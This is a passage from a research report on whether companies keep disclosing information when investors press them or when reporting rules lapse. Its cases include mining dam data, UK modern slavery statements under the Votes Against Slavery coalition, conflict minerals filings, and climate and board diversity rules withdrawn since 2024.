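| Outside checks | Audits still to come in April 2026 | Optional | Public filings cover some payments |

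Coverage was high among the largest companies in all three campaigns. These companies are easier for a coalition to single out and more likely to have the figures already, and big institutions own shares in nearly all of them. A campaign with few targets can therefore cover most of an industry by value even if it leaves out most of the companies.

The disaster seems to have made the dam campaign much faster. Companies making up half of the listed mining sector by value replied within about ten weeks of the first letter, whereas CDP took years to reach similar coverage. But a disaster is not essential, since companies also disclosed climate data and political spending without any one disaster to prompt them.

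Short factual questions probably helped too. A mining company knows how tall its dam is and can't easily give a vague answer. But companies also know what they paid their trade associations, and many withheld that figure. Factual questions work best when companies don't expect the answers to embarrass them. Three campaigns are too few to show how much each feature contributed.

Many owners of dangerous dams never received the letter. Investors can't press a company that has no shares for sale, and Franks and colleagues found that China, India and Chile were under-represented because fewer of their mining companies are listed. Some dams no longer have an operating company. In 2022, an old diamond mine's dam at Jagersfontein in South Africa collapsed and killed two people. Government records don't depend on who owns a dam, so a new global registry that draws on them contained over 14,000 sites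 by January 2024, compared with about 1,850 from the companies' answers.

### How much of it investors caused

The evidence that investors caused disclosure is strongest for the dams. Companies published answers to the coalition's questions soon after receiving them, and much of this information had never been public. The disaster alone can't explain the disclosure, because large dams had also failed at Mount Polley in Canada in 2014 and at Fundão in Brazil in 2015, and neither failure led the industry to publish comparable data.

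Brumadinho was far deadlier than either, though, and governments were also responding to it. Brazil banned upstream dams in 2019. IISD's *From Voluntary to Binding* (2026) describes how the tailings standard informed Brazil's reforms, while Brazilian legislators set stricter requirements than the standard's. Mining companies might have answered investors partly hoping to influence those laws. Insurers and banks had also joined the investors by late 2019, and mining companies need insurance and loans as well as shareholders. The letter determined what companies published and when, but it might have achieved much less in a year without such a disaster.

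The shareholder proposals that Flammer and colleagues studied probably account for some of the disclosure through CDP, but so does the threat of climate regulation.

That explanation is weaker for political spending, because most of the growth in top scores came after Congress had blocked the SEC from making a rule, when companies had little reason to disclose to avoid one. Companies may still have feared a scandal or a boycott, and shareholders may have targeted those that were already close to agreeing to disclose. But when a company publishes its payments in exchange for a shareholder withdrawing a proposal, the shareholder's request is at least the immediate cause.

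## Rules that lapsed or went unenforced: Burma, conflict minerals, gender pay and modern slavery

Investors obtained dam data, climate data and political spending figures that no general law had ever required. In four other cases, a legislature or regulator had required companies to report, but the authorities later eased the requirement or never enforced it. The US government made reporting on investments in Burma voluntary and stopped enforcing part of a rule on conflict minerals. British authorities suspended enforcement of gender pay gap reporting in 2020 and have never enforced the duty to publish a modern slavery statement.

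### Reports on investment in Burma

In July 2012, the United States allowed new American investment in Burma (Myanmar) for the first time in nearly 15 years. Anyone whose new investments totaled more than $500,000 had to report to the State Department every year on their policies for human rights, workers' rights, the environment, land acquisition and security providers. They also had to disclose payments to Burmese government bodies if these exceeded $10,000 a year, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's submission, *2016 Consultation on Renewing the U.S. Reporting Requirements on Responsible Investment* (2016). Investors in projects with the state oil and gas company had to notify the department within 60 days. The requirements took effect on 23 May 2013.

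Institutional investors supported the rule from the start. In October 2012, 21 of them signed Conflict Risk Network's *Reporting Requirements on Responsible Investment in Burma* (2012), which called the requirements "a vital mechanism to ensure transparency". Many of the signatories had worried about the decision to allow new investment at all.

The first five reports appeared in July 2013. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US Govt’s Burma Responsible Investment Reporting Requirements* lists three from investment funds and two from Crowley Marine Services and Hercules Offshore. That October, the investor network wrote to Capital Group, a fund manager, calling its report "grossly inadequate" and asking it to file again. It also urged Coca-Cola, Ford and GE to submit thorough reports that named their business partners and described the risks they had found. All four companies replied.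 By July 2014, the US embassy's website included reports from Coca-Cola and Capital Group.

The law already required those reports, so the letters may have affected only how much detail the reports contained. Kathy Mulvey, the network's director, said in 2014 that some reports gave investors valuable information but several left out critical facts. She also said that some companies might be defining "investment" too narrowly, and she thought the omissions could be as revealing as the submissions. The unravelling argument uses the same reasoning, which works only if readers know which companies should have filed.

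By January 2016, the State Department had received 32 reports from companies in manufacturing, oil and gas, and services, according to IHRB. The coverage rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many investors had crossed the threshold. Enforcement seems to have been light. In *Renewal of US reporting requirements BHRRC comment*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked the government to penalise companies that filed nothing or filed false information, and to make clear that passive shareholders had to report. In *Comments On The Reporting Requirements On Responsible Investment In Burma* (2016), the University of Chicago's Global Human Rights Clinic asked the department to publish examples of adequate and inadequate answers and to send notices to investors who failed to comply. It also wanted reports from clothing and footwear brands that bought from Burmese suppliers.

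In a letter that EarthRights published, a group of mostly Burmese organisations asked for the reports in the Myanmar language because few people living near a project could read them in English. The groups supported renewing the requirements because they offered "transparency that would not exist if they were not required". The groups had an interest in keeping the rule, but they had also tried to get the information without it.

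The State Department began renewing the requirements in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection*, published in May 2016, and the government raised the threshold to $5 million. President Obama ended the sanctions on Burma on 7 October 2016. Compliance with the reporting requirements became voluntary, as Cleary Trade Watch reported.

The rule ended because its legal authority depended on a declared national emergency. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Supporting Statement*, that authority came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president declared the emergency over, the government could no longer require the reports, however useful they had been.

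No report filed after that date has come to light, and no investor request that companies keep filing has either. Both may exist, since the embassy had less reason to post reports once they were voluntary, and investors often write to companies privately. But reporting may well have stopped. Burma was a tiny part of the business of a company such as Coca-Cola, so not reporting on it would hardly affect the share price, and an investor pressing for a report could no longer cite a required template or deadline.

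### Conflict minerals after April 2017

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have financed themselves by controlling mines and taxing trade. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires listed companies to report on their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. Under the SEC's rule, a company whose products need one of these metals must make a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin and file the result on Form SD. If it has reason to believe the metal may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must also investigate its supply chain and file a longer Conflict Minerals Report. In some cases the rule also requires an independent audit.

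The first reports, filed in 2014, gave little information. Yong Kim and Gerald Davis examined filings from more than 1,300 companies and found that almost 80% could not say which country their minerals came from. Only about 1% could state with confidence that their products were free of conflict minerals. A metal passes through traders and smelters before it reaches a component maker, and the company at the end of the chain may have thousands of suppliers to question.

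Business groups sued to overturn the conflict minerals rule. A federal appeals court left most of it standing, but held that forcing a company to say its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" violated the company's freedom of speech. On 7 April 2017, after the case ended, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that filed only the results of its country-of-origin inquiry. A company could therefore skip the supply chain investigation, the longer report and any audit with little risk of SEC enforcement.

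The announcement left the statute and the rule in place. Companies still had to file Form SD, and a later Commission could decide to enforce the rest. Investors had written to the SEC to defend the rule when its acting chairman reopened the matter earlier that year.

For 2016, the first reporting year after the announcement, 1,153 companies filed, 5.6% fewer than for the year before. This small decline is weak evidence about voluntary reporting, because companies still had to file something. The deadline was also 31 May, less than eight weeks after the announcement, so most companies had already spent months sending questionnaires to their suppliers.

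The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted about 1,320 filers in 2014, 1,230 in 2016 and 1,080 in 2019. The number fell by about 3.5% a year before the SEC staff's announcement and about 4% a year afterwards. Mergers and delistings probably explain part of the decline in both periods. On this evidence, the announcement made little difference to how many companies filed. Walmart, however, did not file, although the law still required it to.

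The GAO also reviewed a sample of the filings and found that the share of companies that could say whether their minerals came from the region rose from about 30% in the first year to about half in the second, and stayed near that level after 2017. But the SEC had not stopped enforcing the country-of-origin inquiry, so the supply chain investigation is a better test of whether companies comply without enforcement. Most companies that had been filing the longer Conflict Minerals Report kept filing it. Even so, a company can put less work into the report each year, and a reader would struggle to notice if the text hardly changed.

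Pressure from customers is a likely reason companies kept investigating. Electronics and car makers ask their suppliers to list the smelters they use on a standard industry template. Those suppliers send the template to their own suppliers, including many unlisted companies with no duty to file with the SEC. A company in the middle of the chain has to collect the answers to keep its customers, and can reuse them in its own report. Since 2021, a European Union regulation has also required importers of these metals to investigate where they come from.

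### Pay gap reports in the first lockdown

British regulations introduced in 2017 require employers with at least 250 staff to publish figures on their gender pay gaps, including the mean and median gaps in hourly pay and bonuses and the shares of men and women in each quarter of the employer's pay range. Because every employer calculates the same figures and enters them on a government website, readers can compare employers and see which ones have not reported. After the first deadline in 2018, the Equality and Human Rights Commission pursued late employers and eventually announced that every employer it believed the rules covered had reported.

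On 24 March 2020, the day after the first national lockdown began, the government and the commission suspended enforcement for that year. Private employers had 11 days left before their deadline. About half of the employers covered by the regulations had published by then, compared with nearly all of them a year earlier.

Most of those that didn't report must have had the data. The figures described pay in spring 2019, so employers had had almost a year to calculate them, using the same method as in the two previous years. Half still reported, which shows that many employers will publish a figure without a penalty for failing to, at least when the work is nearly finished, but that coverage can fall quickly even then.

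The pandemic makes this a poor test of what employers would do in a normal year. The human resources staff who prepare the figures were busy sending people home and working out whom the government's furlough scheme would cover, so an employer may have put off its report without meaning to hide its pay gap. The figures for 2018 and 2019 are public, so researchers could check for concealment by comparing the earlier gaps of employers that reported in 2020 with those of employers that did not.

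The following year, the commission delayed enforcement by six months, to October 2021, and most employers reported. An employer that stopped reporting in 2020 therefore had good reason to expect to have to resume soon, and it kept the payroll systems needed to do so.

Investors had little to do with either the fall or the recovery. Many of the employers covered are public bodies, charities or private companies with no outside shareholders. Even for listed companies, staff, job applicants and newspapers were the main audience for the figures.

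### Modern slavery statements and a threat to reject the accounts

Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. The law lists topics that a statement "may" include, but Mondaq's *Modern Slavery Act* reports that a company can lawfully address none of them and that the authorities have never taken enforcement action.

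Rathbones, a British wealth manager, set out to do some of that enforcement itself. In 2014, before the Act passed, it organised investors with £940 billion in assets to support the reporting duty. In 2020, it started Votes Against Slavery, an investor coalition that checks statements from the FTSE 350, the 350 or so largest companies on the London market. According to Rathbones' *Votes Against Slavery 2024-5*, staff review the statements in January, and in March the coalition writes to companies whose statements fall short. If those companies do not fix the problem by their annual meetings, members may vote against the annual report and accounts.

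This threat takes investors little effort. They vote on the accounts every year anyway, so nobody has to draft a shareholder proposal or collect support for one. Rathbones considered filing tailored resolutions but decided they would take a lot of time for arguably minimal effect. It also writes to companies in which it holds no shares on behalf of members that do, which spares those members most of the work and reduces free riding. Each member decides for itself how to vote.

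In the United States, an investor with more than 5% of a company might lose the right to file the short ownership form if it tied its vote to a demand in this way. In Britain, legal advice that PRI commissioned from the law firm Linklaters suggests that investors are allowed to agree on how to vote.

The table below shows the results. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Rathbones. The earlier ones come from PRI, the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Dame Sara Thornton welcomes Rathbones Group Plc Votes Against Slavery report* and IFA Magazine's *Rathbones targets modern slavery on multiple fronts in 2023 campaign*. The campaign added AIM, London's market for smaller growth companies, in 2024.

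| Year | Investors | Companies contacted | Companies that then complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20 | 22 | 20 by year end |
| 2021 | 97 | 61 | 59 by year end, all 61 later |
| 2022 | 122 | 44 | 39 by the end of June, 41 later |
| 2023 | – | 29 | – |
| 2024, FTSE 350 | 154 | 32 | 31 by year end |
| 2024, AIM | 154 | 126 | 81 by year end |
| 2025, FTSE 350 | 168 | 26 | 25 by early October |
| 2025, AIM | 168 | 60 | 39 by early October |

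These are the campaign's own counts, but the statements are public, so anyone can check them. The letters probably caused many of the changes. In 2022, one company published a compliant statement less than 24 hours after the coalition told it that members would vote against its annual report. Companies also told the coalition several times that no other investors were asking about their slavery statements. That year, every remaining company had promised to make changes by the end of June, and the coalition did not have to vote against any accounts.

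Frasers Group, the sportswear retailer, took the longest of the early targets to comply. The coalition first wrote to it in 2020, and it complied in January 2022. Its founder, Mike Ashley, owned most of the shares, so other investors did not have enough votes to reject its accounts, whatever they threatened.

The campaign has no comparison group, though the non-compliant companies that received no letter could have served as one. In 2020, Rathbones found 285 statements in the FTSE 350, of which 190 met all three formal requirements. The target list had only 22 names, so at least 73 of the other 95 statements came from companies that received no letter. If few of those companies fixed their statements that year, the case for the coalition's influence would be much stronger. A longer target list may also explain some of the reported rise in non-compliance. The commissioner said that non-compliance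 nearly tripled in 2021 and partly blamed the pandemic, but this seems to compare the 61 companies contacted that year with the 22 contacted in 2020.

Most of the failures at large companies were easy to fix. All 32 of the FTSE 350 companies contacted in 2024 had published a statement. Nine had left out the date of board approval or of the director's signature, and the coalition only wanted three more to make the board's approval clearer. Thirteen had let their statements go out of date. At C&C, a drinks company, the board had approved the statement and the chief executive had signed it, but the company had forgotten to show the signature on the published version. It added his name after the coalition wrote, and his job title after the coalition pointed out that it was also missing.

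Smaller companies were harder to persuade. Of the 126 AIM companies contacted in 2024, 34 had published no statement. By the end of the year, 64% had complied, compared with 97% of the FTSE 350 group. Eleven did not reply, and six said the Act did not apply because they were below the turnover threshold, so some of the gap reflects doubt about who had to report. But writing a first statement also takes more work than adding a date to an existing one, and a small company has less reason to fear that a vote against its accounts will make the news.

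Companies that correct a failure can also lapse again. Over six years, Rathbones found 194 failures at 160 FTSE 350 companies and says over 90% were corrected, according to News Anyway's *Rathbones finds 194 modern slavery reporting failures at FTSE 350 firms* (2026). If each failure is one company in one year, at least 34 were repeats. The yearly target lists add up to 214, so the total of 194 probably omits some targets. Rathbones had worked with Personal Assets Trust, an investment company, since 2022, and found its statement out of date again in 2024. Investors evidently have to check every year, much as a regulator would.

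The coalition grew from 122 investors in 2022 to 168 in 2025, but the assets they managed fell from £9.6 trillion to £2.96 trillion. Average assets per member fell from about £79 billion to £18 billion, which suggests that some very large investors left. So far this has not lowered compliance in the FTSE 350, perhaps because a company that only has to correct a date will do so regardless of who asks.

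### Compliance without much content

A company can meet every requirement of section 54 with a statement that contains very little information. After the first two campaigns, Rathbones said most of the companies it had contacted saw the statement as a "single, perfunctory exercise". By 2026, it had concluded that reporting had made the risk of slavery more visible but had not consistently led companies to manage it.

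Meetings sometimes achieved more than letters. Rathbones met an executive of Eco Animal Health, which makes medicines for farm animals, and asked for more detail throughout its statement. The company's 2025 statement was much longer. After a similar meeting, AB Dynamics, which makes car-testing equipment, asked for help finding a training provider, and Rathbones introduced it to a human rights organisation. But in 2024 the coalition met only 14 of the 158 companies it had contacted. Checking a statement for a signature takes minutes, but judging whether a company really investigates its suppliers requires knowledge of its business, and there is no deadline or pass mark to hold it to.

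Rathbones wants the government to make the Act "a more effective tool for investor engagement" (*31 of 32 FTSE 350 companies comply with UK S54*, 2025), and has never claimed that investors can replace the state. The government now proposes to take over much of the investors' work. The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which reached the House of Lords on 18 November 2026 (Home Office, *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026), would require companies to cover six topics or explain why they had nothing to report. Companies would have six months to publish and would face a maximum penalty of £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever was higher.

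The UK government has also announced a law that would require businesses with a turnover above £350 million to look for and address human rights abuses in their supply chains from December 2027. The announcement followed a review that found the existing system relied too much on voluntary action and reporting (A&O Shearman, *UK Government To Introduce Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Regime*, 2026).

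### Explaining the four results

| | Legal situation | Investor pressure | Coverage | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burma | Voluntary from October 2016 | Letters while the duty lasted, none known since | 32 reports by January 2016, none known after October 2016 | Uneven |
| Conflict minerals | Duty remained, but SEC staff stopped enforcing part of it in April 2017 | Letters to the SEC defending the rule | 1,153 companies for 2016, down 5.6% | About half could say whether minerals came from the region |
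| UK gender pay | Duty remained, but enforcement stopped for one year from March 2020 | Little | About half of employers by the usual deadline | Fixed figures, so little room to cut detail |
| UK modern slavery | Duty remains, never enforced | Yearly letters and a threat to vote against the accounts | In 2024, 31 of 32 large and 81 of 126 small companies complied after a letter | Formal requirements met, contents often thin |

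The work companies had already done helps explain the conflict minerals filings in 2017, but such work isn't enough by itself to keep companies reporting. British employers had also done most of their work when enforcement stopped, and half of them still missed the deadline. The pandemic is one difference between the two cases. Another is that the SEC never excused companies from filing Form SD, while British employers heard that nobody would pursue them if they filed nothing. Earlier work also can't explain why conflict minerals filings held up until 2019, since companies had to question their suppliers again every year.

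Rules in other countries did not affect the British pay figures, and they matter only a little for slavery statements. Two of the AIM companies that Rathbones contacted said they followed Canadian or South African rules instead. For conflict minerals, the European regulation may have supported reporting after 2021, and companies could anticipate it for several years before that.

The prospect of enforcement could have influenced companies in all three cases where the duty survived. British employers knew that the suspension covered a single year. Companies subject to the slavery rules had heard promises of a tougher law since at least 2022. The prospect was less clear for conflict minerals. The House of Representatives voted in June 2017 to repeal section 1502, but the Senate did not, so renewed enforcement was still possible. In Burma, by contrast, the sanctions had ended and companies had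 no particular reason to expect the reporting duty to return.

Customers probably did more than investors to sustain reporting on conflict minerals, because they could stop buying from a supplier that didn't answer. The evidence that investor pressure worked is strongest for modern slavery statements. Companies that had ignored the law for years complied within months of receiving a letter from investors, and one complied within a day.

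But Votes Against Slavery could rely on a law, section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act. Parliament had already decided which companies must publish a statement, how often and who must sign it, so the coalition could tell a company that it was breaking the law and exactly how to comply. Critics could hardly accuse the coalition of making policy without a vote. If Parliament repealed section 54, the coalition could still write to companies asking for a statement, but it would have to persuade each one that the statement was worth publishing.

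## Climate, sustainability and board diversity rules withdrawn since 2024

Since 2024, American and European authorities have withdrawn, narrowed or delayed four reporting rules: the SEC's climate rules, the European Union's sustainability reporting law, the US greenhouse gas reporting programme and the Nasdaq stock exchange's board diversity rule. Companies' reports from 2025 and 2026 are the most recent evidence on voluntary disclosure, but they are a less direct test than they seem, because only Nasdaq's rule took effect for nearly all the companies it covered before it ended.

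### What happened to the four rules

The SEC's climate rules would have required listed companies to describe their material climate risks and how they managed them, and to report the effects of severe weather in a note to their audited accounts. Larger companies would also have had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions where material, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). An outside party would have had to attest to their Scope 1 emissions, which come directly from a company's operations, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the energy it buys.

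The SEC stopped defending its climate rules in March 2025 but still wanted the federal appeals court to go ahead with the case. The court refused that September and said the SEC had to decide for itself whether to repeal, change or defend the rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025) reports. The SEC's May 2026 proposal to repeal them drew more than 19,000 comments, most of them copies of three form letters, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). The SEC was still reviewing the comments at the end of August and does not appear to have finished by November. The rules remain suspended, and the SEC's 2010 guidance on climate risk still applies.

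The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires much more. Companies must report on subjects such as climate change, their workforce and corruption under common European standards, and an outside party checks the reports. They must consider both how these subjects affect their finances and how their business affects people and the environment, a test known as double materiality. The original directive applied to listed companies and to large companies that met two of three thresholds: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover and 250 employees, according to the law firm Eubelius (2026).

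In February 2026, the EU raised these thresholds through the sustainability Omnibus, a package of amendments. A company now has to report only if it has more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The Spanish law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) estimates that this exempts more than 80% of the companies in the original scope. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to change their national laws.

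Most of the exempted companies had never filed a report under the directive, so the Omnibus cancelled a future duty for them, much as the SEC's repeal would. Only large listed companies had to start with fiscal 2024, and the EU had already postponed the next group's first year from 2025 to 2027. Spain had not written the directive into national law. A smaller group of companies reported for 2024 but now falls below the thresholds, and this group matters most for the question of voluntary reporting. The Omnibus provides an exemption for them for 2025 and 2026.

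Under the US greenhouse gas reporting programme, individual sites report their emissions to the government, which publishes the reports. About 8,200 large emitters must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). In September 2025, the EPA proposed permanently ending this requirement for 46 source categories, according to its fact sheet *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the programme but would not have to report again until 2034.

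The EPA had not adopted this proposal by November 2026, but it had twice postponed the reports on 2025 emissions, first from March to October 2026 and then to March 2027. It attributed the second delay to more than 50,000 comments it still had to consider and a reporting website that was not ready (The National Law Review, *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, 2026). Two environmental groups sued. The duty to report remains, but the figures will come out almost a year later than usual.

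Nasdaq's board diversity rule, which the SEC approved in August 2021, required most companies on the exchange to publish a yearly table of their directors' self-reported gender, race or ethnicity, and LGBTQ+ status. Most companies also had to have at least two directors from under-represented groups or explain why they did not. On 11 December 2024, a federal appeals court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight. The majority held that the rule had too little to do with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, such as preventing fraud. Nasdaq said it would not appeal. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which says it led the challenge, argues in its statement *NCLA Tells SEC* (2026) that the climate rules have the same legal defect.

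### What companies say they will do

The software company osapiens surveyed 403 managers in late 2025 and early 2026 at companies with at least 1,000 employees in Britain and several other European countries. About a quarter of the companies expected to fall outside the CSRD's scope. Of these, 90% intended to continue or expand their reporting, and 86% expected to be able to keep preparing reports in line with the CSRD, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Nog steeds veel rapportage over duurzaamheid, ook zonder verplichting CSRD* (2026).

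There are several reasons to discount these figures. A quarter of 403 is only about 100 companies, and the survey included no companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, which the Omnibus exempts regardless of turnover. Many of the respondents run sustainability or compliance departments and would probably like to keep them. Osapiens also has an interest in the results because, as ESG Dive points out, it sells reporting software. The survey also found that 84.5% expected weaker regulation to eventually leave fewer resources for reporting, so managers who sincerely intend to publish next year's report could still lose the budget for later ones.

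When osapiens asked respondents about the benefits of reporting, 43.8% mentioned greater trust from investors, the same share that mentioned meeting the requirements of customers and partners. Slightly more, 49.2%, mentioned a better understanding of climate, supply chain and operating risks.

American businesses have told the EPA that they want the government to keep requiring greenhouse gas reporting, at least in part. They said the programme helps them comply with foreign laws and show that their products have low carbon intensity, according to The National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). A company can publish its own emissions without a federal programme, but a buyer or foreign regulator may not accept a figure that no government recognises. These businesses evidently doubt that voluntary reports could fully replace mandatory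 ones.

### What companies published

The table shows how coverage changed for each rule, using the same group of companies where the available counts allow it. "Small and mid-sized" refers to companies in the Russell 3000.

| Rule | Companies and report | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rules | S&P 500, sustainability report | 2024 | 6.8 percentage points lower in 2025 |
| SEC climate rules | Small and mid-sized US companies, sustainability report | 2024 | 17% fewer reports in 2025 |
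| SEC climate rules | Leading US companies that reported in 2025 | 100% | 87% reported again in 2026 |
| CSRD | 200 early reporters | 200 for fiscal 2024 | 196 for fiscal 2025 |
| US greenhouse gas programme | Large emitters | About 8,200 a year | 2025 reports not due until March 2027 |
| Nasdaq diversity rule | Listed companies, board matrix | Nearly all had to publish | No matching count known |

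Sustainability reporting among S&P 500 companies fell from a very high level. The Governance & Accountability Institute's *Amid Changing ESG Rules, U.S. Companies Continued to Step Up Sustainability Reporting* (2025) put coverage in 2024 at 99% of the S&P 500 and 94% of the Russell 1000. The 6.8-point drop, equivalent to about 34 companies, comes from a different count in the *2026 State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure Report* (2026) and is the first its researchers have seen in four years. The previous year's report in the same series, UCLA's *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2025* (2025), found that disclosure of emissions and net zero goals was still growing.

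Some of these companies may have published late rather than stopped reporting. *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite shifts* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that Teneo, the consultancy behind the 87% figure, found that many companies published later in 2026 than in 2025. A count that closes in September would include a company that publishes in November among those that stopped. If the missing 13% did stop, and the same share stopped every year, about a third of reporters would be gone within three years. The reports due in 2027 should show whether these companies stopped or were only late.

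Smaller companies have pulled back more clearly. SustainabilityHQ's *A Reporting Paradox* cites data from The Conference Board and the analytics company ESGAUGE showing that close to 300 companies that published a report in 2024 did not publish one in 2025. Small and mid-sized companies accounted for most of the decline, the first in the survey's five years. SustainabilityHQ lists weaker investor pressure as one likely cause, along with lawsuits over misleading green claims and legal threats against the bodies that set voluntary standards. Smaller companies are also less likely to come under reporting laws in California or Europe, and they never had many sustainability staff, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

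The SEC's climate rules never took effect, so losing them cannot have directly caused any of these American declines. A company might have started reporting to prepare for the rules and stopped when it saw that they were not coming. It would then have been responding to the threat of regulation, like the companies Reid and Toffel studied. Nobody seems to have compared companies that began reporting around 2022, when the SEC first proposed its rules, with those that began earlier. The comparison would be useful because the earlier reporters already had reasons to publish before the proposal.

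EY (2026), one of the largest accounting firms, followed the first 200 companies to publish a report under the standards of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). By the end of March 2026, 196 of them had published again, although the directive did not require 94 of those 196 to do so. Only three of the 196 reports lacked outside assurance, and only one company had switched to a draft of simpler standards.

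But the Omnibus had not released most of those 94 companies. Some were based outside the EU, and others were in countries that had not yet put the CSRD into national law. The latter could expect their governments to do so eventually, and many still had to publish some non-financial information under the older European law that the CSRD replaced. They were also among the first 200 to report the year before, which suggests that they were unusually enthusiastic or well prepared. EY's count shows that companies will voluntarily follow a detailed standard, with assurance, at least for a second year. It is much weaker evidence of what a medium-sized manufacturer will do after learning that it will never have to report.

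EFRAG, the body that drafts the European sustainability reporting standards, analysed 905 assured reports for fiscal 2025, up from 656 for 2024, according to XBRL International's *What 905 ESRS statements reveal about ESG reporting in Europe* (2026). EFRAG enlarged its sample, so the increase does not show that more companies are reporting.

Some smaller European companies report voluntarily and thoroughly. The consultancy Scholz & Friends Reputation examined 53 reports for 2024 and 2025 that used the EU's voluntary standard for small and medium-sized companies. About 80% of the companies chose the fuller version of the standard, and about 85% added figures that it did not require, according to Haufe's *Warum Unternehmen freiwillig mehr liefern, als der VSME verlangt*. Because the study covered only companies that had published a report, it does not show what share of the companies released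 from mandatory reporting still report.

### What companies dropped from the reports they still publish

American companies have removed climate commitments from their legal filings faster than they have publicly abandoned them. The Society for Corporate Governance (2025) reports that the number of companies disclosing a net zero or carbon neutral commitment in their annual reports to the SEC fell by 16% compared with fiscal 2023, and the number disclosing an emissions reduction goal fell by 19%. Mentions of emissions themselves fell by only 5% in a year. Removing commitments first makes sense for a company worried about liability, since a promise made honestly can still turn out to be wrong.

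Counts that include other public documents show a much smaller change. The Conference Board's *Last Year, Just 25% of Big Companies Used "ESG" in Their Report* (2025) reports that 87% of the S&P 500 disclosed climate targets in both 2023 and 2024, and Tonello's *Emission Impossible* reports 84% for 2025. The two sets of counts may cover different companies, but they suggest that some companies removed their targets from SEC filings and kept them in sustainability reports, which carry less legal risk.

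The wording of sustainability reports has changed more than anything else, and many companies appear to have kept the report but stopped advertising it. In 2023, 40% of S&P 100 companies used "ESG" in the report's title. The share fell to 25% in 2024 and to 6% among the companies that had reported by April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). Teneo found the term in 4% of titles in 2026, and found that 32% of companies issued a press release with the report, down from 62% a year earlier. Yet the average report was still 69 pages long, and the share of companies that had completed or were working on a double materiality assessment rose from 41% to 51%.

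About 13% of companies mentioned a sustainability reporting standard in their SEC filings, down from 17%. In Teneo's sample, however, the share that aligned their sustainability reports with the International Sustainability Standards Board's standards doubled to 14%. Comparing companies has probably become slightly easier using sustainability reports and slightly harder using filings, but most companies still do not use the same standard in either.

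In Europe, EY found that second-year reports were shorter and that fewer companies disclosed whether they paid adequate wages. Companies also relied heavily on provisions that let them postpone reporting on harder topics, such as workers who are not employees. The standards permit these omissions, so they don't show what happens when a reporting duty ends. Reporting also improved in some ways. 83 of the 196 companies found and corrected errors in their earlier figures, which they would have little reason to do if they expected nobody to check their reports.

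A company that drops Nasdaq's matrix can still appear to report on diversity. SEC rules still require listed companies to say whether, and if so how, they consider diversity in choosing board candidates, but the rules don't define diversity, so a company can comply with a paragraph about diversity of skills and viewpoints. Without the matrix, readers can often still work out the number of women on a board from names and photographs, but they can't reliably work out directors' race or sexual orientation that way.

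### What investors asked for

Investors have asked both governments and companies for climate disclosure. Hundreds of institutions told the SEC they wanted standard disclosure, and in February 2025 more than 160 investors signed a statement urging the European Commission to preserve the substance of its sustainability reporting rules. Investors have made fewer visible requests for the European companies released from those rules to keep reporting, perhaps because many of these companies are unlisted and have little to do with institutional investors.

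Shareholders have kept asking American companies for emissions figures, as the vote at NVR and the three similar proposals that ISS supported in 2026 show. ISS-Corporate's *Climate Action 100+* reports that 97% of the coalition's target companies, which investors have pressed hardest, disclose Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and nearly nine in ten disclose Scope 3, the emissions of their suppliers and customers. These rates are well above the usual level for large companies worldwide. But the coalition chose the world's biggest emitters, which also face the most attention from regulators, so the gap does not measure the coalition's influence.

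Investors have played a smaller part in the argument over the greenhouse gas programme. They usually ask for a company's total emissions, while the EPA collects figures for each site. Readers can use totals to compare two electricity companies, but not to identify which power station is responsible or to check a total against the sites that make it up. Even if investors got every company to publish, they would have to ask for much more than they do now to replace the federal data.

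Investors asked for board diversity data well before Nasdaq required it. In 2017, New York City's comptroller asked 151 companies to publish a matrix of their directors' race, gender and skills. State Street said that from 2021 it would vote against the chair of the nominating committee at S&P 500 companies that did not disclose the racial and ethnic make-up of their boards. ISS recommended votes against the responsible directors at many companies whose boards had no women or no members of racial or ethnic minorities. The ISS policy concerned board composition, but a company with a diverse board had to disclose its directors' diversity to get credit for it.

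Most of this pressure ended within about three months of the court's ruling. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street removed or softened their board diversity expectations in their 2025 voting guidelines. On 11 February 2025, ISS announced that it would stop considering diversity in its recommendations on directors of US companies. Glass Lewis kept its policy but began flagging the recommendations the policy affected, so clients could take a different view.

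However, investors did not turn against diversity programmes. In early 2025, about 98% of votes at Costco went against a conservative group's proposal questioning the company's diversity policies, and about 97% did so at Apple. Large asset managers must have voted with the majority to produce such margins. They had stopped telling companies to be diverse or to show that they were, but they would not tell companies to end their diversity programmes.

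### Why climate and board diversity are hard to compare

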